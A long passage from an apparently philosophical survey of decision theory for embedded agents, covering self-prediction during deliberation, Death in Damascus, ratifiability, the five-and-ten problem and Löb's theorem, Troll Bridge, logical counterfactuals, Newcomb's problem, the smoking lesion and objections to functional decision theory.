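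Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, also count Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, among the opponents of the strong thesis. But they think Joyce and Levi disagree mainly about words, since Joyce classes intentions as a kind of belief and Levi doesn't. Both Joyce and Levi accept that an agent can set aside the evidence of her past behaviour while deciding.

Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, use an idea from the philosopher Richard Moran to explain why an agent who is still deciding doesn't predict its choice as other people would. When someone is asked whether she believes it is raining, she normally looks at the weather rather than into her own mind. Similarly, a hotel guest who is asked whether he will have toast today considers whether to have it. If the owner then asks whether he expects to order toast, he can only answer by considering the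 same thing again. While he is deciding, he learns what he will do by making the decision rather than by the method other people would use to predict him.

Liu and Price allow that the guest's phone could use his past orders to work out the odds of what he will order now. If we count the guest and the phone together as one agent, that agent has a probability for its present choice. Liu and Price prefer not to count the phone as part of the agent, because it takes no responsibility for the decision. *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), a reply to Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, objects that he never considers the most plausible version of the view he attacks.

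Whether software can predict its own choice while making it is largely a matter of design. A developer can build a program with a forecasting module that runs while the rest of the program chooses, or one that has to stop forecasting to choose. The strong thesis fails for the first program unless we don't count the module as part of the agent. That still leaves open how the forecast should affect the choice.

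### What the dispute means for EDT and CDT

EDT can do without probabilities for acts if the agent treats conditional probabilities as basic, instead of defining P(S | A) in the usual way as P(S & A) divided by P(A). The agent can then be 99% sure that, if it takes one box, Newcomb's predictor foresaw this, without assigning any probability to taking one box. Levi himself accepts theories that use only such conditional probabilities, but he rejects Jeffrey's version of EDT, which gives a probability to every proposition, including those about the agent's present acts.

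CDT has no P(A) in its formula, but it may need one anyway. In Newcomb's problem it uses q, the agent's probability that the forecast was "one box". Let r be the agent's probability that it will take one box. If the predictor is right 99% of the time about both kinds of agent, then

q = 0.99r + 0.01(1 − r)

so an agent with a value for q also has a value for r. Hájek concludes that CDT needs probabilities for options whenever acts are correlated with states. Levi uses the same kind of link to argue that Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem at all. A causal agent can ignore the issue there, since taking both boxes is better by $1,000 for every q. In other problems the best act depends on q.

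### Death in Damascus

The standard example, which Gibbard and Harper borrowed from literature, is about a man in Damascus who knows he is due to meet Death at midnight. He can stay or go to Aleppo, and he will survive if Death is waiting in the other city. Death is good at predicting where he will be.

Let survival be worth 10 and dying 0, let the journey cost 1, and let Death be right 90% of the time, whichever city the man picks. If p is the man's probability that he will go to Aleppo, Death is in Aleppo with probability 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p. CDT then gives:

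- Aleppo: 10 × (0.9 − 0.8p) − 1 = 8 − 8p
- Damascus: 10 × (0.1 + 0.8p) = 1 + 8p

| Probability of going to Aleppo | Value of Aleppo | Value of Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| 43.75% | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 8.2 |

Whichever city the man expects to choose, the other looks better. This doesn't conflict with Joyce's rule, because the man's forecast of his own act matters only as evidence about where Death is. Without a value for p, he would have no probability for where Death is, and CDT could not compare the two cities.

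EDT does not have this problem. His chance of survival is 10% given either choice, so Damascus is worth 1 and Aleppo 0, and he stays at home in Damascus.

### Ratifiable acts

Jeffrey proposed a test for such cases. An agent should suppose that it has made a final decision to perform an act, update its probabilities on that decision, and check whether the act is still the best option. If it is, the act is ratifiable.

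Jeffrey introduced the ratifiability test to make EDT take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Suppose that the predictor forecasts the agent's decision, and that the agent could still act differently after deciding. An agent that has decided on one box is 99% sure that the million is there, so taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $991,000. If it has decided on both boxes, the values are $10,000 and $11,000. Taking both is worth more in either case, so it is the only ratifiable choice. Jeffrey later conceded that the test does not make EDT agree with CDT in every case. Joyce objects that the reasons for using the test are themselves causal, and other theorists have since combined it with CDT's formula. Some reinforcement learners, which learn by trial and reward, can settle only on ratifiable policies.

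In the Damascus case, neither choice passes the test. Once the man has decided to go to Aleppo, p is 1, so staying in Damascus is worth 9 and leaving is worth 0. Once he has decided to stay, leaving is worth 8 and staying is worth 1.

He might toss a coin instead. Suppose that the journey is free and that Death, who can't forecast the toss, is equally likely to be in either city. Each city is then worth 5, as is tossing the coin, so a man who has decided to toss it has no reason to change his mind. A program may not have such an unpredictable coin. If it draws its random numbers from a seed, a predictor that knows the seed can forecast the toss.

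J. Dmitri Gallow and David Barnett have proposed choosing the option that fails the test by the smallest margin. With the costly journey, Aleppo falls short by 9 and Damascus by 7, so the man should stay, as EDT also recommends. Jack Spencer objects that this rule sometimes forbids an option that the agent will in fact take and that has better prospects than any other. In other problems, several options are ratifiable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats both kinds of case, those with no ratifiable option and those with several, as an open problem.

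### Deliberation as a process

Brian Skyrms models deliberation as a series of small revisions. The agent starts with a probability for each option, calculates their expected utilities, raises the probability of any option that does better than the current average, and repeats. One such rule multiplies each option's current probability by 10, adds the amount, if any, by which the option's expected utility exceeds the average, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. If the man in Damascus starts out 90% likely to leave, that probability falls to 54%, then 50%, then 47%, and continues towards 43.75%. At 43.75% the two cities have equal expected utility, so the revisions stop.

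In this model, deliberation consists of revising the probabilities an agent assigns to its own options, which directly answers Spohn's complaint that such probabilities serve no purpose. Skyrms also used the model to connect decision theory with game theory. If two players who can predict each other well both deliberate this way, the points at which neither has reason to revise its probabilities correspond to the equilibria that game theorists study.

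Even if the man's deliberation ends in a probability of 43.75%, he will still end up in one city or the other and will then have evidence that he should have chosen differently. Frank Arntzenius and Joyce both accept that rational deliberation can end in a probability. Arntzenius thinks that the man's regret counts against the act he ends up with, but Joyce disagrees. Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood reject both answers because they hold that deliberation should settle on an option.

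### A program that defies its forecast

The man in Damascus can at least find a probability for his choice that his own reasoning doesn't change, but some programs can't. For example, if a program reads a forecast of whether it will output 0 or 1 and then outputs the other number, the forecast will always be wrong. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) proposes that, similarly, even full information about a free agent and its situation will not always make its act predictable, although nothing in its decision procedure is random.

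Anyone who keeps their forecast secret can easily predict the contrarian program's output. If the program reads a 0, it will output 1. But no forecast that the program reads before it acts can be correct.

An agent that predicts itself can't keep the forecast secret in this way. If it runs a copy of itself to find out what it will do, the copy must first run another copy, and so on forever. No other method works for every program either, because for any forecasting routine that always produces an answer, a programmer can write a program that runs the routine on itself and does the opposite of what it predicts. Exact self-prediction before acting therefore fails in general, though it can succeed for a program that ignores the forecast or does what it predicts.

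An agent can avoid the problem by forecasting a probability instead of a definite choice. Let g(p) be the probability that a program outputs 1 after reading the forecast "1 with probability p". The forecast is correct if g(p) = p, which makes p a fixed point of g. If g has no jumps, it has at least one fixed point, because its graph starts on or above the line y = p at p = 0 and ends on or below it at p = 1, so the two must meet. For example, a program with g(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p becomes less likely to output 1 as the forecast probability of 1 rises, and 56.25% is a correct forecast for it. A program that always outputs 1 when p is below 1/2 and 0 when p is above 1/2 has a fixed point only if it outputs 1 with probability 1/2 when p = 1/2, much as a reflective oracle randomises. With this approach, the agent learns only how likely it is to make each choice.

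### Forecasts that make themselves true

A curve can also meet the diagonal more than once, which means that more than one forecast would come true. Suppose that 10% of a bank's customers withdraw their savings in a normal week, but that 90% would withdraw them if a newspaper forecast that more than half would. Forecasts of 10% and 90% would both come true, but the second might ruin the bank. A forecaster who cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer the first.

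If Joyce is right about intentions, every deliberating agent is in a similar position. Whether the diner believed she would order red or white, she would be right. Since either belief would be accurate, she has to choose between them based on her preferences. An agent built only to predict itself well could settle into any habit it happened to expect of itself, including a bad one.

### Do language models know what they will do?

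*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models predict their own behaviour better than other models can. The researchers trained models to answer questions about how they would respond to a prompt, such as whether they would favour a short-term or a long-term option, without first writing the response. They also trained other models to predict the first models' behaviour from records of it. The first models predicted their own behaviour more accurately, even when the other models were stronger. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour by further training, its predictions about itself changed too. They did not get these results on more complex tasks, or on questions unlike those in the training data.

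A year later, Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) used a stricter comparison in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They asked open models about grammar and about which word was likely to come next, then compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to the text. If a model has special access to itself, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a nearly identical model. Song and colleagues found no sign of this. Their study shows that agreement between a model's answers and its behaviour can come from knowledge that a similar model shares. It doesn't refute the earlier study, because Song and colleagues didn't train the models to predict themselves and asked about different things.

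Both results could occur even if models can't observe their own workings. A model that is asked which option it would favour can partly work out its answer and then report it, much as Moran's deliberator learns what she will do by deciding. Another model, with different weights, can't do this as well, so the first has a real advantage in predicting its own choice. One could call this self-knowledge in a thin sense, but the advantage comes from running the same computation that produces the choice. The models tested were also much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, so their failures on complex tasks may not carry over to newer models.

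These experiments also don't test Levi's thesis, because each model made its prediction in one run and its choice in another. If a model writes a prediction and then chooses in the same run, the prediction becomes part of the text it responds to. An accurate prediction might then show only that the model tends to do what it has just said it would do.

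## How can an agent work out what would follow from an act it will not take?

To choose between acts, an agent has to compare what would follow from each, including those it will not take. This may be impossible for an agent that knows its own workings well. If a deterministic program can prove that it will take act A, then the assumption that it takes act B contradicts its code, so asking what would follow from B means asking what would follow from a contradiction.

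If the agent is certain that it won't take B, the probability P(S | B) that EDT uses is 0/0, which is undefined. Treating conditional probabilities as basic, as Levi would allow, avoids the division by zero but doesn't determine what the probabilities should be.

CDT has a different difficulty. One common way to apply it is to draw a causal graph of the world, cut the act off from its causes, and set it to each option in turn. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, object that an accurate model of a program consists of transistors and has no single point that stands for the act, so somebody has to decide where to cut.

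If an agent is slightly uncertain about which act it will take, the probabilities conditional on each act are defined, but they may not be sensible. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that is almost certain to take the worse of two acts and would take the better one only if cosmic rays hit its circuits. Suppose the left path is worth 5 and the right path 10, but a damaged agent also makes other errors that reduce the total by 100. Conditional on going right, the agent expects 10 − 100 = −90, so it goes left, and damage remains the only thing that could make it go right.

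### The five-and-ten problem

The best-known example is almost insultingly simple. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant write the agent and its world as two short programs, each of which can refer to the other's code. The world program pays whatever amount the agent outputs. The agent program works as follows:

1. For a long but limited time, search for proofs of sentences of the form "if the agent outputs 5, the world pays x, and if the agent outputs 10, the world pays y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10.
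2. On finding such a proof with x greater than y, output 5.
3. Otherwise, output 10.

If the search is long enough, the agent takes the $5, even though one would expect it to find no proof that $5 is better and so to take the $10.

This happens partly because of what "if" means in formal logic. "If A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. When the agent outputs 5, the sentence "if the agent outputs 10, the world pays 0" is true simply because the agent doesn't output 10.

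The other ingredient is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. With □P for "P is provable", it states:

□(□P → P) → □P

If a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. An article in Inference explains why this is surprising. If the system's axioms are sound, everything it proves is true, so "if P is provable, then P is true" holds for every P. But the system can prove that statement only when it can also prove P.

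Now let P be the sentence "if the agent outputs 5, the world pays 5, and if the agent outputs 10, the world pays 0". The argument runs:

1. Suppose that P is provable. The agent's search will then find a proof of it.
2. In P, x is 5 and y is 0, so the agent outputs 5.
3. The world pays 5, which makes the first half of P true. The agent does not output 10, which makes the second half true as well.
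4. So if P is provable, P is true. Anyone who reads the two programs can check this, and the agent's own proof system can check it too.
5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

No step of the proof contains a mistake, and P is true, but the agent goes wrong by treating P as information about what taking the $10 would have brought. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof spurious. More generally, a spurious counterfactual is a belief that makes an act look bad only because the agent isn't going to take it.

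Searching longer doesn't help, because it only makes the agent more certain to find the spurious proof. Demski and Garrabrant admit that the example is slightly rigged, since the agent takes $10 by default and needs a proof to take $5. An agent that looked through short proofs first and acted on whatever it found would take the $10, because the genuine proof is very short. But if we replace the world program with an equivalent one that is harder to analyse, the genuine proof gets longer while the spurious one hardly does, and the agent finds the spurious one first.

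People can have equally strange beliefs about acts they won't take. Someone who knows she will take the $10 may think that she would have to be blind to take the $5. This does no harm, because the belief is about the worse option. Demski and Garrabrant think the problem shows that nobody has a precise account of how to work out what would follow from an act one won't take, though people do this without effort. They aren't worried that future machines will actually take the $5.

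### Remedies and their costs

Designers of learning agents often rely on forced exploration, in which the agent takes each act with some small probability and sees what happens. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat the ordinary rounds as a separate case and learn nothing about them from exploring. The agent also needs many similar decisions to learn from.

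Even then, exploration shows only what happens when the agent departs from its usual policy. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. A rare, random theft might go unpunished, so exploration would teach the agent that stealing is worthwhile. If it made stealing its normal policy, the interviewer would see this in the code and not hire it. *An environment for studying counterfactuals* describes another failure, which occurs when predictors can't tell when the agent will explore. In Newcomb's problem, for example, an agent that normally takes both boxes but explores by taking only the opaque one will probably find it empty, because the predictor expected it to take both.

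Another remedy is to make the agent immediately take any act it proves it won't take. The proof's conclusion would then be false, so a consistent system can't contain such a proof. This blocks the five-and-ten argument, because an agent that completed the argument could then prove that it won't take the $10.

Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that gets much the same protection from the order of its search. It considers the possible outcomes from best to worst and takes the first act it can prove leads to the one under consideration. In the five-and-ten problem, it starts with $10, proves that outputting 10 pays $10, and stops. If it could prove that it won't take some act, it could also prove that this act leads to the best outcome, since anything follows from a contradiction. It would then take that act, unless it had already found another way to the best outcome, in which case the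 proof does no harm.

This agent is a definition rather than a usable program, because no program can always determine whether a proof exists. It is of little use when outcomes depend on chance and nothing definite is provable. Its method can also misjudge programs other than the agent itself. For example, suppose a program always outputs "Low", where "High", "Med" and "Low" yield 3, 2 and 1. The method can prove that this program never outputs "Med", so it can prove that "Med" would yield 3, and it may recommend "Med" as the best choice.

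An agent that stops its proof search early enough takes the $10 by default, but a limit that strict also cuts off the proofs the agent needs in a complicated world. A more generous limit doesn't prevent spurious proofs, because a version of Löb's theorem holds for agents with limited resources. Critch (2016) proved this version in *Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* and applied it to cooperation between programs. Garrabrant once conjectured informally that proof length could separate real consequences of an act from spurious ones, and Troll Bridge began as a counterexample.

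### Troll Bridge

In this problem, an agent can cross a bridge or stay where it is. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as faulty logic. Most of the results on the problem are due to Sam Eisenstat. In the version in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, the agent gets 10 for crossing if the standard axioms of arithmetic are consistent and 0 if they are not. It gets 5 for staying.

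Consider an agent that reasons from those axioms and takes the act with the highest payoff it can prove. Suppose it can prove that crossing pays 0, and crosses anyway. It can also prove that staying pays 5, so it would cross only if it had proved that crossing pays more than 5. It has then proved two incompatible payoffs for an act it takes, so its axioms are inconsistent. In that case the troll blows up the bridge, and crossing does pay 0. So if "crossing pays 0" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, it is therefore provable, so the agent stays.

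Staying is a defensible choice for this agent because it can't prove that its own axioms are consistent, and so can't prove that the bridge is safe. But its certainty that the bridge would blow up seems wrong.

In a version with probabilities, this reasoning leads to a serious mistake. The agent takes the act with the highest expected payoff, except that it crosses at once if it ever gives crossing a probability of zero. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses for that reason. If the agent thought there was a 1% chance of an explosion, crossing would be worth 0.99 × 10 = 9.9, far more than staying. But the same Löbian argument makes it certain that crossing pays 0, so it never weighs the risk. Forced exploration doesn't help if the troll also punishes exploratory crossings. An agent that learns from both experience and proofs might cross safely for a long time, then discover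 the argument and never cross again. A simple trial-and-error learner, which proves nothing about itself, will keep crossing if it starts out optimistic enough.

One could argue that the agent is right not to cross, because crossing really would show it to be inconsistent. But I find it hard to see how that argument could be limited to the troll bridge problem.

A chess player who assumed that only a fool would make a surprising move, and that a fool would go on to lose, would reject good moves for no good reason. But the rule that causes this kind of mistake also prevents spurious proofs in the five-and-ten problem, so dropping it brings those proofs back.

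### Logical counterfactuals

A more ambitious remedy is a theory of logical counterfactuals, which would determine what follows from supposing that a program outputs something it doesn't output. FDT needs such a theory too, since it relies on claims about what would happen if a decision procedure had a different output. The usual account of "what would have happened", based on the possible worlds most like the actual one, doesn't work here because the same program, given the same input, has the same output in every possible world.

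Soares and Fallenstein write that if one program breaks the laws of logic, a theory would have to settle which laws it breaks and what happens to other programs. An exact copy should presumably change its output too. It is much less clear what should happen to a program that only imitates the agent 80% of the time, or to one that reasons in a similar way without referring to the agent. They report no satisfactory theory and aren't sure that the questions have answers.

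*A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* suggests that the agent should reason about a constructed counterfactual agent instead of itself, so that its conclusions don't feed back into its own choice. Its author had not checked the idea with a theorem prover. *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* criticises the whole project, starting from a robot that takes X, later simulates its own source code, and finds that the code outputs X. If the robot had taken Y, either the code would have been different or the same code would have had a different output, and only the second option requires impossible worlds.

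### The same problem under determinism

Philosophers face a similar choice about the laws of nature. Dorr points out in *Against Counterfactual Miracles* that if someone had blinked once more a moment ago, it seems that the distant past and the laws would both have been the same. But if determinism is true, the past and the laws together entail that she didn't blink then, so at least one of them would have had to differ. On David Lewis's account, which many causal decision theorists adopt, the past would have been the same until just before the blink, when a small "miracle", a local violation of the actual laws, would have made her blink.

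Arif Ahmed used this problem to argue against causal decision theory (CDT). In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Suzie believes in determinism and must choose between two bets on a proposition P. P is true if the state of the world in the distant past, together with the laws of nature, determined that she would take Bet 2.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +$10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | +$1 | −$10 |

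If Suzie takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. If she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses $1. But her choice affects neither the past nor the laws, so CDT uses the same probability q for P for both bets. Bet 1 is then worth 11q − 1 and Bet 2 is worth 11q − 10, so CDT recommends Bet 1, which she is certain to lose if she takes it. EDT recommends Bet 2.

Ahmed's other bet is about the laws themselves. An agent is 99% confident in a deterministic theory L, must either affirm or deny it, and cares only about saying something true. Kment shows in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* that CDT wrongly recommends denying L if it uses Lewis's account. If L is true and the agent will affirm it, denying it would have taken a miracle that broke L, so the denial would also have been true. If L is true and the agent will deny it, affirming it would have taken such a miracle, so neither statement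 would have been true. If L is false, only the denial is true. Denying L therefore never does worse than affirming it, and does better if L is false, which the agent considers 1% likely.

*Confession of a causal decision theorist* (Elga 2021) proves that changing the account of counterfactuals is not enough. The proof covers every theory that values an act by its expected outcome on the supposition that the agent performs it, which includes EDT and the usual forms of CDT. In one problem, an agent affirms the laws of nature by raising its hand. In a second problem, H is the proposition that the state of the world in 1900, together with the laws, determines that the agent raises its hand. The agent gets a large prize if H is true and a small one for keeping its hand down. This has the structure of Newcomb's problem, so a causal theorist should keep the hand down.

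Let a be the probability that the laws hold, on the supposition that the hand goes up. If the hand goes up and the laws hold, H is true, so on that supposition H has a probability of at least a. A theory that recommends keeping the hand down, however large the first prize, must give H at least as high a probability on the supposition that the hand stays down. But if H is true and the hand stays down, the laws have failed. So on the supposition that the hand stays down, the laws are false with a probability of at least a, and denying them is at least as good a bet as affirming them. No theory of this kind can therefore give the causal theorist's answer to one problem and the obvious answer to the other.

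Defenders of CDT have replied in several ways. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, tell the agent to ignore any combination of act and state that it knows would break the laws. In Suzie's table, this leaves −$1 for Bet 1 and +$1 for Bet 2, so she takes Bet 2. In an ordinary Newcomb problem, the predictor can be wrong without breaking any law, so the agent still takes both boxes. Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, doubts that CDT recommends taking both boxes in every version of Newcomb's problem. Kment proposes that agents use EDT assuming that facts beyond their influence determine their act, use CDT assuming the opposite, and average the results, weighted by the probability of each assumption.

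Others keep CDT's formula but change its inputs. Gallow's *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking* (2022) offers an account on which neither the laws nor the initial state of the universe would have been different if the agent had acted differently. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* considers adding impossible worlds, which brings it close to the logicians' project. Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (2024) treats the laws as a kind of predictor. What the agent expects to do then affects which act looks best, as in the Damascus case. Fusco uses this to avoid an assumption in Elga's proof about how a causal theorist must evaluate both problems. Joyce denies that the bet on the past is a genuine Newcomb problem.

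### What would count as a solution

The philosophers' solutions don't carry over easily to programs, because they appeal to worlds with different laws, which are possible even if remote, whereas it is impossible for a program to have an output other than its actual one. If an agent in the five-and-ten problem has proved that it will take the $5, and it follows Sandgren and Williamson's rule of ignoring combinations that can't occur, it ignores every outcome of taking the $10. Their theory then forbids it to take the $10.

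Philosophers mostly test a theory against cases where they think they know the right answer, and ask for a principled reason behind its verdicts. Soares and Fallenstein instead want a formal procedure that takes a description of any environment and an agent in it, and identifies the agent's best act. By that standard, a theory is incomplete if a person has to decide which counterfactuals are relevant. *An environment for studying counterfactuals* proposes judging counterfactuals by results, in a framework where the agents with good counterfactuals are the ones that succeed. Demski and Garrabrant object, as they do to Orseau and Ring's model, that only a designer outside the problem can compare agents in this way.

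Chakraborty, Pym and Caulfield (2026) propose that an agent could have done otherwise only if there is a sequence of steps it could have carried out, given what it observes and its resources. This restricts which alternatives count, but a deterministic agent that has proved what it will do still needs to know in what sense the other steps were open to it.

Meulemans and colleagues address acts of probability zero. When their embedded agent considers an act that its policy never takes, it concludes that it must be in a different universe from the one it assumed, and uses its prior to work out which. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, an agent that always cooperates may conclude that in a universe where it defects, similar agents defect too. Mutual cooperation can therefore be an equilibrium. The method replaces 0/0 with a definite number, but whether that number is sensible depends on the prior.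 A simplicity prior should give high weight to a universe where taking the $10 yields $10. With a prior that links taking the $10 to broken circuits, the agent would still take the $5.

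## How should an agent choose when others can predict or copy it?

Even an agent that can work out the consequences of each act has to decide what to hold fixed when comparing them. In *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett argues that CDT, EDT and FDT disagree mainly about this. CDT holds copies and forecasts of the agent's decision fixed, while EDT and FDT usually let them vary with the decision.

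### One box or two

People who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem argue that the money is already in place. The agent knows that a friend who could see into the opaque box, and who wanted the agent to leave with as much money as possible, would advise taking both. The transparent box adds $1,000 whether the opaque one holds a million dollars or nothing.

One-boxers answer that if the predictor never errs, the agent can leave only with $1,000,000 or with $1,000, and should choose the million. Causal theorists reply that an agent that took one box and got the million would have had $1,000 more if it had taken both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this reply, which Howard Sobel has defended. But if the agent is a program and its exact copy made the forecast, the reply relies on a case in which the program and its copy give different outputs, and nobody has a good theory of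 such cases.

The main argument for taking one box is that one-boxers end up richer. If the predictor is 99% accurate, they average $990,000, while two-boxers average $11,000. Joyce and other causal theorists reply that the predictor rewards irrationality by giving the two kinds of agent different options. Most two-boxers take $1,000 when the alternative is nothing, while most one-boxers take $1,000,000 when they could have had $1,001,000.

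Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, accept that a problem can be rigged in this way. A predictor could reward only agents who always pick the option that comes first in the alphabet, and that would be no reason to adopt "alphabetical decision theory". But they consider Newcomb's problem fair, because the payoff depends only on which boxes the agent takes, not on how it decides, and any agent can take one box. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, points out that causal theorists won't accept this definition of fairness, because they think the payoff also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't control.

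As a compromise, a causal theorist can agree that someone who expects to face the predictor should first become the kind of person who takes one box, but still hold that taking one box is irrational when the time comes.

### The smoking lesion

Many philosophers reject EDT because of a different case, set in an imaginary world where smoking doesn't cause cancer. Instead, a lesion makes the people who have it love smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get that cancer. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000.

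Suppose 80% of smokers have the lesion and 20% of non-smokers do. A smoker's chance of avoiding cancer is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.99 = 20.6%, and a non-smoker's is 79.4%. EDT therefore values smoking at $207,000 and refraining at $794,000. CDT values smoking $1,000 more highly than refraining, however likely the agent is to have the lesion. Most decision theorists side with CDT here, because giving up smoking doesn't change whether the agent has the lesion.

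Defenders of EDT have a reply known as the tickle defence, which Ellery Eells developed. If the lesion works by producing a craving, the agent can notice the craving before it decides. Its choice then gives it no further evidence about the lesion:

P(cancer | craving & smoke) = P(cancer | craving & refrain)

So EDT recommends smoking after all. By the same reasoning, it recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem if the predictor relied on beliefs and desires that the agent can observe in itself.

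Sjölander (2026) observes in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* that if the lesion doesn't affect people's beliefs, it can influence smoking only in people who follow neither EDT nor CDT. For everyone else, the theory they follow and their beliefs determine the choice. An agent that knows it follows EDT therefore has some reason to doubt that the statistics apply to it.

The tickle defence assumes that agents have a lot of self-knowledge. David Lewis objected that some agents don't know their own beliefs and desires, or don't choose by them. In 2023, Simon Huttegger worked out a version of the defence based on Skyrms's model of deliberation. He notes that EDT and CDT may still disagree if the predictor knows more about how the agent decides than the agent does. A developer who can run and inspect a model may well be in that position.

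Soares and Fallenstein describe a case of this kind. An AI system that trades shares thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who is known to be honest, and who can read the system's code, finds out whether the scandal is real. Suppose she then sends a demand for $100 million, but only if exactly one of these is true:

- There is no scandal and the system will pay.
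- There is a scandal and the system will not pay.

The message explains all this to the system. EDT then recommends paying, because paying would be evidence that there is no scandal, for a loss of $100 million, while refusing would be evidence of a scandal, for a loss of $150 million. But a system that pays will get the demand whenever there is no scandal, which is 99.6% of the time, so its expected loss is $100.2 million. A system that refuses gets the demand only when the scandal is real, and its expected loss is $0.6 million. CDT recommends refusing because the payment has no effect on whether there is a scandal. An evidential theorist can avoid the larger expected loss by choosing a policy before the message arrives, but that changes the theory substantially.

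### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares want a theory that recommends both taking one box and smoking. They argue that even a causal agent would treat the two problems differently if it could commit in advance. It would accept an offer to bind it to taking one box before the predictor made the forecast, because this would make the million much more likely. It would turn down an offer to bind it to not smoking, because that would not lower its risk of cancer.

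Yudkowsky and Soares explain the difference with calculators. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world will both answer 7336 when asked for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. If one of them correctly gave a different answer, the other would too. But if both calculators happen to be pink, supposing that the first were green implies nothing about the color of the second. Yudkowsky and Soares call the link between the answers subjunctive dependence. A predictor who models the agent is like the second calculator, whereas a lesion doesn't compute anything about the agent's decision.

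Their formulas show exactly what changes. Each theory picks the act a with the highest expected value V, given observations x:

- EDT: E(V | Act = a, Obs = x)
- CDT: E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)
- FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

The operator "do" sets a variable to a value and recalculates only what depends on that variable. In the last line, the variable is the output of the agent's own decision procedure, given the agent's probabilities P, its graph G of what depends on what, and its observations x. In Newcomb's problem, setting this output to "one box" changes both the act and the forecast, so FDT values the two options as EDT does. In the smoking lesion, setting it to "smoke" does not change the chance of cancer, so FDT agrees with CDT.

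In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) use similar examples to make the case for FDT to philosophers. An FDT agent stays in Damascus, as an EDT agent does, because leaving wouldn't improve its chances. It refuses to pay in the blackmail problem.

### Objections to FDT

The graph G has to show which other things depend on the agent's decision procedure, and nobody knows how to construct it in general. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) doubts that there is always a fact about which things do. He imagines a foreign calculator that puts a minus sign in front of every positive result and leaves it off every negative one. It could be running the same algorithm as ours with a different notation for the answers, or a different algorithm, and its physical workings don't seem to determine which. It is easy to say that two instances of one AI model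 run the same procedure, at least when they receive the same input, but harder to say whether a model and its slightly retrained successor do.

Schwarz also argues that if an agent supposes that FDT gives a different output in the problem it faces, it must decide whether FDT's outputs in other problems would change too. If they would, the agent might choose an act in this problem because of the advantages of a different act in another problem.

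Yudkowsky and Soares admit that working out these dependencies may be the largest open problem for their theory. They consider it a technical problem because mathematicians reason well enough about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, and people can often tell when someone is predicting them. This is a fair defence of pursuing the theory, but it doesn't include a method that a programmer could implement.

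Other objections are about FDT's advice in cases where the dependencies are clear. Schwarz imagines a blackmail victim who can avoid ruin with a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is very good at predicting who will pay, so people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Under FDT, the victim should refuse. Schwarz finds this insane, because the victim is already being blackmailed and can no longer choose not to be.

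In MacAskill's starker Bomb case, FDT recommends taking a box that contains a bomb. Someone must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn him to death if he takes it, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb there because she predicted that he would take the right box. She would not have put it there if she had predicted that he would take the left one. She is long dead, but she left a note explaining all this.

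Defenders reply that a person who would take the left box will almost certainly never see a bomb in it. Resolving before the forecast to take the left box saves $100 and carries a 1 in 10^24 risk of death. Someone who turned down that trade would have to value his life at more than $10^26. MacAskill can accept this arithmetic, because his objection is about what to do after seeing the bomb.

Schwarz also doubts that FDT agents always do better, even in the long run. In his Procreation case, a man is deciding whether to have children, which would make him miserable. His father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore tells him to have children, and men who follow it lead worse lives than men who follow CDT. A commenter on Schwarz's post objected that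 such cases are contradictory if the father's choice is certain to match the son's. Schwarz replied that he meant the match to be likely, not certain.

### Selling boxes to a causal agent

Causal theorists often say that their agents do worse in Newcomb's problem only because they are given worse options. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) try to rule out this explanation with a case in which a causal agent could decline to play and lose nothing, but chooses to play.

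A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. Both know that her predictions are right 75% of the time. Any box the buyer takes therefore has a 25% chance of containing $3, so it is worth $0.75 on average, which is $0.25 less than he paid. EDT and FDT both recommend buying nothing.

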